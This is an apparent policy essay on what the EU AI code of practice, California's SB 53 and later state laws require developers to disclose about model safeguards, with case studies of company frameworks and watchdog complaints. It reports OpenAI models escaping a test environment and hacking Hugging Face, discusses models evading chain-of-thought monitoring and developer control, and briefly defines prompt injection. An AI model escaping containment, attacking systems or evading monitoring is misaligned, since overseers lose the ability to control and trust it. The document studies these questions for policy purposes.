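Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only summaries of their framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the developer decides unless the AI Office objects. A developer could argue that a public summary would add nothing to safety because officials already have the full report. But independent researchers may find weaknesses that the developer and officials missed, and knowing which safeguards to test helps them do so. The chapter gives some support to the case for publishing, because it lists cooperation with independent researchers among the ways to monitor a model after release.

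If a developer publishes a summary of a Model Report, the summary must include high-level descriptions of its safeguards and of the results of its risk assessment. A conscientious developer would name each kind of safeguard (level 2), but a few sentences about "technical and organisational measures" might meet the requirement. The public has no right to see the limitations that the developer must report to the AI Office.

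The developer also removes whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's SB 53, Measure 10.2 does not require the developer to mark or explain what it removed, so readers may not know that anything is missing. The measure sets no deadline.

A model needs no public summary if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that would materially raise the risk.

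The reference model can be one that has been through the code's full risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. In the second case, the model needn't have passed any assessment under the code, but the developer must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore release a small, cheap model in 2027, compare it with one from early 2025, and publish nothing about its safeguards. The exemption is much less useful for a new flagship, which would normally beat its predecessors on the benchmarks. The developer must still justify using the exemption in the Model Report.

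### Who signed the code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few signatories that have models with systemic risk, so most of the smaller companies on the list will never write a Model Report. An earlier version of the Commission's list included Accexible and Cyber Institute, which are no longer on it.

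xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has promised to give the AI Office Model Reports, but must find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For information about safeguards, this is the better half of the bargain, because the transparency chapter's form hardly covers them.

Meta is the most prominent American developer missing from the list. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are missing too.

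According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that do not sign the code must report the measures they have taken to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the law. The Commission gives the example of a gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with those in the code. A thorough gap analysis would cover much of what a Model Report does, including the safeguards, but a company could choose a form of explanation that reveals less.

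The code nevertheless influences what officials expect from everyone. The think tank interface describes it as a guide to how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concludes from the requests sent in August 2026 that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be meeting its three chapters in some other way.

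ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts that companies that sign the code will face fewer audits and simpler information requests, while companies that don't will face more documentation and independent evaluations. If so, the AI Office could know more about the safeguards of a company that rejected the code than about those of one that signed it.

### What signatories have published

OpenAI published its own account of its compliance, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. It points readers to several public documents, including the system cards that come with major releases; the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave; and the Preparedness Framework, which covers how the company manages severe risks. The newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI's practices "align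 with emerging legal requirements", including the code. OpenAI repeats this on a customer help page, *EU AI Act*.

The Model Spec corresponds to the specification of behaviour that the code requires in Measure 7.1, and the Frontier Governance Framework looks like the public version of a Safety and Security Framework. But OpenAI doesn't identify any document in its statement as the summary of a Model Report. It may regard its system cards as sufficient, since the code prescribes no format, or it may have decided that no summary was necessary. Either position could be consistent with Measure 10.2, and outsiders can't tell which one OpenAI takes.

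Other developers' public frameworks also overlap with the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the code's rules on mitigations with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the code was final, and Meta has one although it refused to sign the code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched the measures in an earlier draft to passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, and cautioned that a match did not indicate legal compliance.

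## California's SB 53: what must be published and what is filed in confidence

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Their only regular confidential filing concerns models they use internally. Under the EU code, by contrast, developers give officials a full list of a model's safeguards and publish a summary at most. But the code requires much more detail about safeguards than SB 53 does.

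### From SB 1047 to a disclosure law

Before SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, created a state board to issue guidance, and required developers to hire outside auditors. The public and the Attorney General would have received redacted safety records, and the Attorney General could have requested the unredacted versions.

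Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do. He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. According to Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the group's final report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and three weeks later Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53, which already covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

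To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed much of the verification from SB 53. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and made assessments of internally used models confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

The argument resumed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. State officials said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now wants a tougher version.

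### Who the law covers, and for which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework or address catastrophic risk in their reports, so a start-up that trains a huge model with investors' money may have to publish very little. Industry groups objected to this during the bill's passage, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The governor's working group had also warned against thresholds based on company size. From 2027, California's Department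 of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the Legislature can change them.

The law covers only "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

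- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside an AI model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

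Much safety work falls outside this definition. A developer doesn't have to mention how it stops a model from encouraging self-harm or producing sexual images of children. On a natural reading, it also doesn't have to mention how it stops a model from helping a human hacker, because the cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. California's list also omits large-scale manipulation, which signatories of the EU code must always consider.

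### The safety framework

Section 22757.12 contains the main disclosure duties. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects:

1. Building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them.
3. Applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments.
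4. Reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report.
7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
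9. Running the company so that staff actually follow these processes.
10. Assessing and managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

Items 3, 4 and 5 matter most for safety methods, and the word "approaches" weakens all three. A developer might write, "We apply safeguards in proportion to the risks we find, and senior staff review whether they are adequate before release." That sentence describes an approach to items 3 and 4 without naming any safeguard, so it reaches only level 1. Another developer might promise to screen the inputs and outputs of any model that crosses its biology threshold, which is level 2. Either statement seems to satisfy the law's wording.

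SB 53's use of the word "approaches" could be read more strictly. Courts must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the framework would disclose "the measures used to mitigate catastrophic risks". The working group wanted the public to know which mitigations a company had applied and how they related to particular risks. But the law sets no standard for its disclosures, and industry groups thanked legislators for changing the level of detail required of the framework. A court would probably find it hard to read "approaches" as requiring companies to name every safeguard.

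Even a detailed framework describes what the developer intends to do with its models in general, not which safeguards a particular model has. Changes to the framework may be more revealing. The developer must review it at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a developer drops a promise to filter biology data, for example, readers should be able to see the change and the reason for it.

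### The transparency report

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. "Deploy" means to make the model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a model that only the company's own staff use doesn't need a report.

The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items describes a safeguard. The restrictions come closest, but like an acceptable use policy, they only list what users may not do.

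Large developers must add four summaries:

| Required summary | What it could reveal about safeguards |
|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework | Which dangers the developer tested for, and perhaps whether the safeguards were on during the tests |
| Results of those assessments | How well the safeguards worked in combination, if the tests included them |
| The extent to which third-party evaluators took part | Whether anyone outside the company examined the model |
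| Other steps taken to fulfil the framework | Which safeguards the developer applied, if the framework promised any in particular |

Only the last summary is likely to cover the safeguards themselves, and its contents depend on the framework. If the developer promises in its framework to use a classifier for every model above a biology threshold, the report on such a model should include the classifier. If the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", it could argue that it has complied by reporting, for each later model, that it applied appropriate safeguards.

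SB 53 doesn't require the report to explain how the developer built a safeguard, so it never requires level 3. The EU code requires a complete list of safeguards in Model Reports, but SB 53 does not require one in its report, so a reader can't infer anything from a safeguard's absence.

A developer can satisfy the whole duty with a system card, which many companies already publish with each new model, as long as it contains the required items. The law encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but doesn't require them. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies were already doing, so the main effect on those companies may be to require them to continue.

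### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

For instance, a company might black out a paragraph and write: "We removed the list of topics that triggers our biology classifier, because it would help people evade it." The reader learns that the company has a biology classifier that works from a list of topics, but doesn't see the list. An honest description of a redaction can therefore reach level 2 even when the redacted passage would have reached level 3.

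Companies will seldom need to redact anything under SB 53. The law requires descriptions of approaches and summaries of results, and a company can write both without including a trade secret. A company must mark and explain its redactions, but not the details it leaves out of a summary. This requirement is most useful when a developer publishes an edited version of a fuller internal document.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed even the requirement to justify withholding information. They argued that the law should not require companies to disclose confidential information, which would make justifications unnecessary. But readers would then be unable to tell whether a company was keeping a safeguard secret or had none.

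SB 53 also omits SB 1047's provision expressly allowing the Attorney General to request unredacted copies. The five-year rule preserves the unredacted text in case an investigator needs it, but officials don't routinely receive it.

### Why a published sentence now counts for more

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own framework, so the promises it chose to make there become legal duties. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. These bans aren't limited to the required documents, so they should also apply to blog posts and executives' interviews.

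If a large developer states that it removed pathogen research from a model's training data, readers have somewhat more reason to believe it than before 2026, because the company risks a penalty if the statement is false and an employee who knows it is false has some legal protection for reporting it. The law also covers misleading statements, so a company that advertised a classifier but had switched it off for some customers could be penalized even if every word it published was true.

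In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four kinds of risk, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-September the company had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for either. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

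If OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out of its system cards, it may have failed to summarise the results of its assessments. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its framework. OpenAI is "confident" that it complies and says that its older Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish results, remains the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replies that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so those results can't fully substitute for the missing tiers.

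The Midas Project could make this accusation from public documents, but it couldn't have used such documents to check whether OpenAI filtered its training data as described. The law makes it riskier for developers to make false statements about training, but it does little to help outsiders verify those statements.

The penalties are also modest. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a first offence, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model it covered. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalty, and only large developers are liable for it, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about its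 safeguards breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

California also has other ways to pursue misleading safety claims. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Developers therefore already had some legal reason to be truthful about safety, and SB 53's clearest addition is the duty to keep the promises in a framework.

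### Why the law may encourage vague wording

The duty to follow its own published framework gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to screen every request with a classifier breaks its framework if the classifier fails for an afternoon, but it can hardly break a promise to use "appropriate technical measures." Either promise describes its approach to mitigation, so a more specific company takes on more legal risk and gets nothing from SB 53 in return. It might gain customers' trust or influence over future standards, but those rewards existed before the law.

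The exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith adds to the incentive to word statements loosely, because a loose statement has more reasonable readings and is therefore easier to defend than a precise one. The exemption is still sensible, since a developer may honestly believe that a safeguard works and later discover that it doesn't.

An earlier dispute shows how ambiguity can help a company. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI rejected that interpretation but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

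Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores the law against ten principles and concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". This is a fair description of the framework but too harsh on the transparency report, in which a large developer must summarise what it did and what it found. The analysis is more persuasive about verification. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit or set any standard for testing safeguards, so a developer can follow its framework fully and still rely on a safeguard that works badly.

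### What the Office of Emergency Services receives

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, if it releases it at all. The transparency report doesn't cover that period, so SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule", which the developer chooses and reports to OES in writing but which the law doesn't require OES to approve.

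Internal use matters because a model's safeguards may be weaker before release. In its complaint, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them while training and experimenting. A system card for the public version might not describe the version staff had been using.

The filings may not contain much about this either. The law requires a summary of the assessment and doesn't mention mitigations. A developer that concluded its internal risks were low because it monitored the model's every action would probably have to mention the monitoring for the conclusion to make sense, but it could do so in a sentence. The law also asks for a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer with no assessment has nothing to file. It would still have to explain in its framework how it approaches internal risks, and if it promised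 regular assessments there, skipping them would be a violation.

The redaction rule applies only to documents that developers publish, so it doesn't entitle them to redact these filings. They have little need to, because they write the summaries themselves. The ban on false statements does cover the filings, and a large developer that fails to send a required summary can face the same $1 million penalty as one that fails to publish a framework.

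Industry groups called quarterly filing unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might target the filings. OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the filings are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information, but only about critical safety incidents. OES does not have to report, even in general terms, what developers have told it about the models they use internally.

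## What the documents published under SB 53 say about safety methods

The frameworks that OpenAI, Google and xAI published during SB 53's first year name some kinds of safeguards (level 2) but don't explain how the companies built them (level 3). Phrases like "may include" and "as appropriate" are so common that readers often can't tell whether a given model has a given safeguard. Reports on individual models can fill some of these gaps, mainly with evidence of how well safeguards work.

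### One framework or two

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. When SB 53 came into force, these five companies could adapt their voluntary policies or write separate documents to comply with the law.

In December 2025, Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's outline of the framework lists the risks covered (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control). It also mentions a tiered system for evaluating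 capabilities and an "approach to mitigations", but doesn't name any mitigations. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic says that policy may go beyond the law or differ from it.

OpenAI made the same choice in May 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, it kept the older Preparedness Framework alongside it.

The split between compliance documents and voluntary policies affects which promises are binding. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under the California law. Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, but this probably applies only to commitments in the compliance document. If a company dropped a safeguard from its voluntary policy, SB 53 wouldn't clearly require it to publish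 a justification.

Google kept a single framework and updated it in April 2026. A GovAI staff member tentatively welcomes the single framework in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, having argued earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need separate documents. Meta also revised its existing policy that month. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which the company calls "significantly updated and more rigorous", and a safety report on its model Muse Spark. xAI published its first framework for SB 53 on 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect, and a new version six months later.

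### The safeguards they name

OpenAI's framework is 20 pages long, and its section on safety mitigations has two paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" suited to each model's abilities and how it is released, which is level 1. It then names classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. These would be level 2, but OpenAI presents them as ways to find out whether it needs further measures. The framework doesn't mention refusal training or the filtering of training data.

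OpenAI discloses more about its security mitigations. It says it protects unreleased weights from theft with encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and physical building controls. Since it publishes this much about protecting its weights, fear of helping attackers doesn't easily explain why it names so few of its defences against misuse.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists more methods. Its safeguards against misuse "may include" safety post-training, monitoring, account moderation, detecting and patching jailbreaks, verifying users, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report weaknesses). Its safeguards against models that might undermine human control may include alignment training, auditing, monitoring, and limits on what the model can do. Footnotes cite a research paper for more detail, but Google doesn't say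 which of the paper's techniques it uses.

Google says it may wait until a model reaches a dangerous level of capability before choosing specific safeguards. It commits more firmly to a procedure in which staff develop safeguards for such a model, test them against attack and assess the remaining risk. An internal body must find that risk acceptable before external release. When assessing risk, Google may conclude that releasing its model adds little if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Readers therefore can't tell from the framework how strong Google's safeguards have to be.

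xAI's June 2026 framework has the plainest list of safety methods (xAI, 2026). The company lists safety training, which teaches models to recognise and decline harmful requests; system prompts that enforce its refusal policy; and classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Elsewhere it mentions training against deception and sycophancy, monitoring its deployed models, and giving some features only to trusted users. All of this is level 2.

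xAI also reports that its models tend to refuse malicious requests "even without any safety-specific training data". Few companies volunteer this sort of detail, and it complicates outside testing. A refusal from Grok, xAI's chatbot, may not come from a safety method at all.

Parts of xAI's framework may reveal little about xAI. Its general statement on safety mitigations opens with nearly the same sentence as OpenAI's, which appeared a month earlier. Both documents also contain an identical sentence about reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework defines such tiers, but xAI's sections on analysing and accepting risk do not. xAI most likely adapted OpenAI's text and kept a reference to tiers it hadn't defined, though both companies may have worked from a common source.

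Voluntary documents can be more informative than any of these. In a 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic described classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. It also said that it lets some users bypass the blocking classifiers after checking their organisations, security practices and compliance with its policies. The account shows how the safeguards fit together and who is exempt from them, which neither OpenAI's nor xAI's framework explains.

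### Redactions and changes in wording

The passages on safety mitigations in the OpenAI, Google and xAI frameworks contain no marked redactions, but they include so little detail that the companies had little to redact. OpenAI's framework also serves as the public summary of the framework it gives the EU's AI Office, so the office presumably has a fuller text. SB 53 probably doesn't require OpenAI to mark the differences between the two, because the shorter one is its framework for California.

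Comparing versions of a developer's framework can reveal more than reading one version. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) stated that the company "utilizes public benchmarks like" the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge. In the December version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI still promised to outline "quantitative thresholds". By June 2026, the company wrote that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for these weapons, without naming a benchmark or giving a numerical threshold in that passage.

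One would expect this kind of change if the law gave companies a reason to promise less, but it doesn't prove that the law caused it. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, and xAI may be running better tests than before. Still, readers of the 2026 passage can no longer check whether xAI has published a score on a named test, as they could in 2025.

### A procedure for reading the documents

Because the documents differ so much in form, it helps to ask the same questions of each one:

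1. **Which documents applied when the developer released the model?** OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, three months before it published its Governance Framework, so a reader has to judge that release against the Preparedness Framework.
2. **Which kinds of safeguard does the developer mention?** The eight examples in the EU code of practice make a convenient checklist, even for American documents.
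3. **How detailed is each description?** The three levels of detail give a quick way to record this.
4. **Is there evidence of effect, and did the test measure the safeguard?** When OpenAI tested the dangerous capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, it counted refusals as successes, Martino Lena notes. It assumed that the model could have done what it declined to do. This is a cautious way to estimate ability, but anyone who took the resulting scores as a measure of how often the model helps would have it backwards.
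5. **What is the exact wording?** "We train our models to decline" describes current practice. "We will train" is a promise, and "safeguards may include training" commits the company to nothing in particular.

The table applies these questions to GPT-6 Astra and to Grok 4.5, which xAI released in July 2026. The entries for Astra come from OpenAI's framework, Astra's system card and the findings in Astra's safety overview. xAI says the primary purpose of Grok 4.5's model card is to detail the model's capabilities, so the entries for Grok come from xAI's framework.

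| Model | Safeguard | Source and wording | Level | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Classifiers and human review after launch | Framework, May 2026: "we rely on" | 2 | None in the framework |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training to refuse dangerous requests | System card, September 2026: current practice | 2 | Safer answers to difficult requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, without more needless refusals |
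| GPT-6 Astra | Monitoring of the model's reasoning | System card, September 2026: current practice | 2 | A stated limit: monitoring has become less reliable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Protection against prompt injection | Safety findings, September 2026: a result only | 1 | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Grok 4.5 | Training to decline harmful requests | Framework, June 2026: current practice | 2 | None in the framework |
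| Grok 4.5 | System prompt that enforces the refusal policy | Framework, June 2026: "as appropriate" | 2 | None in the framework |
| Grok 4.5 | Classifiers for weapons topics | Framework, June 2026: "as appropriate" | 2 | None in the framework |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or file so that a model reading it will follow them. OpenAI reports that Astra resists this better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the finding doesn't identify the safeguard responsible, so it gets level 1 despite the good result. The comparison is also only relative, so Astra could still fail often.

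### What a reader can infer

The table supports the conclusion that xAI trained Grok 4.5 to refuse clearly criminal requests. In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI says it trains and instructs its "publicly deployed models" to decline them, and it launched Grok 4.5 to the public less than two weeks later. If the statement were false, xAI would risk a penalty under SB 53. The same reasoning is weaker for the weapons classifiers, because xAI could have decided that they weren't "appropriate" for this model.

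OpenAI filtered Astra's training data for safety, although its SB 53 framework never mentions filtering. It disclosed the method in the public summary of training content that it had to publish for the model in the EU, which describes the text as filtered for "quality and safety".

A method's absence from these documents is weak evidence that the company doesn't use it, because SB 53 doesn't require a complete list of safeguards. A company may leave a method out because it relates to a risk the law doesn't cover, because the details are in a report on a particular model, or because the company considers it ordinary training.

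A framework's silence about a method is still some evidence that the company doesn't use it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a company filters dangerous biology out of its data, and that half of the companies that do this mention it in their frameworks. If the company's framework doesn't mention it, the chance falls to 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). If a rule required a complete list and 95% of the companies that filtered their data obeyed it, the same silence would lower the chance to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the word "all" in the EU code matters so much to the officials who receive Model Reports.

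A framework's mention of a safety method can also mislead readers. Google lists user verification among the measures its safeguards "may include", so readers can't conclude from the framework alone that Google verifies the users of any particular model.

### Early accusations of broken promises

Watchdog groups have used these documents mainly to check whether companies keep their promises, and were doing so before the law took effect. In 2025, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had violated its new voluntary policy almost immediately, when it released Grok Code Fast 1. Breaking such a policy was embarrassing at the time, but SB 53 didn't yet make it illegal.

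The first dispute under SB 53 was over an alleged lack of safeguards against deception and sabotage in GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI admitted that the disputed wording was ambiguous but supported its reading by pointing to the model's system card, where it had said that only a model able to act independently over long periods needed the safeguards.

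OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, based on indirect tests and its own experts' opinions, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the rules ambiguous.

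Outsiders can't determine from public documents how autonomous the model was, so the Midas Project's point about timing is the stronger one. A framework does little to constrain a release decision if the company can explain what the framework means in the same week it releases the model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In July 2026, the Midas Project thought xAI might have broken SB 53 by failing to publish a transparency report alongside Grok 4.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Forkast reported that the model launched with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks. xAI has published a model card for Grok 4.5, but it is undated. If it came out after the launch, it missed the law's deadline.

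### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI didn't publish risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and in September 2026 the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 over the omission. This accusation has the most bearing on what the public learns about a model. The group counted at least three OpenAI violations of the law that year up to that point. Forlini found that the June preview of GPT-5.6 had no tiers either. The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of failing to publish a loss-of-control assessment.

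OpenAI promised somewhat less than press accounts suggest. The framework covers four kinds of risk but defines tiers for only three: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, "exploratory". The framework also doesn't tie particular safeguards to each tier, although the Fortune article implies that it does. The tiers describe what a model can do, so publishing them wouldn't have shown which safeguards Astra has.

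Each side could cite wording in the framework. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it an obvious defence. But it also says that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" at launch. If it did review Astra's tiers, it is hard to see why it left the results out of those details.

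OpenAI replied that it complies and that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation, but this doesn't address the main complaint. OpenAI chose the Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so following the Preparedness Framework isn't enough where the two differ. The Midas Project says they differ on loss of control.

The missing cyberattack tier matters less because OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating in its Preparedness Framework. Readers therefore knew how dangerous OpenAI considered the model's cyber capabilities.

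The public does not have OpenAI's judgement of where Astra falls on the Governance Framework's scale for loss of control. The second tier of that scale includes models that can reliably evade monitoring of their chain of thought. In the third, monitoring can no longer rule out that a model is evading human control. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating Astra's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. The public therefore has evidence directly relevant to Astra's tier, and a rare statement of which safeguard the company is relying on.

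The lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI two months later cites older state laws in its caption.

### Comparisons between companies

METR's comparison of twelve policies is a useful baseline, but it covers the voluntary policies companies had published by December 2025. It identifies features they share, such as thresholds at which a model's abilities would require new safeguards. All five developers discussed here have since published new or revised frameworks, so the comparison can't show how they responded to SB 53.

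The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. According to the Center for AI Safety, no developer scored above C+ in the summer 2026 edition. An overall grade can help readers decide how much to trust a company, but they can't learn from it which safeguards the company uses or whether it followed its framework.

The GovAI analysis covers only Google's framework but examines its wording more closely. Its author thinks the April 2026 update improved the framework, especially by making Google assess some risks before they become severe, but criticises Google for promising to involve outsiders only "as needed", without specifying when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has committed to seeking outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Outside review matters because readers can't tell from a published framework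 whether the safeguards it names work.

California may still ask for more detail in these frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues' November 2026 guide to implementing SB 53 lists the level of detail among the choices the state has yet to make.

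## Later state laws and federal bills: New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's SB 53, and each has added a requirement that could reveal more about safety methods. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle safeguards. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit of whether developers keep their promises. Neither addition has taken effect. Three proposals in Congress would go further by having government evaluators or independent organisations examine the models themselves, but none is law.

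AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The laws differ mainly in these respects:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
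| Public documents | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report, redacted audit report |
| Who receives summaries on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
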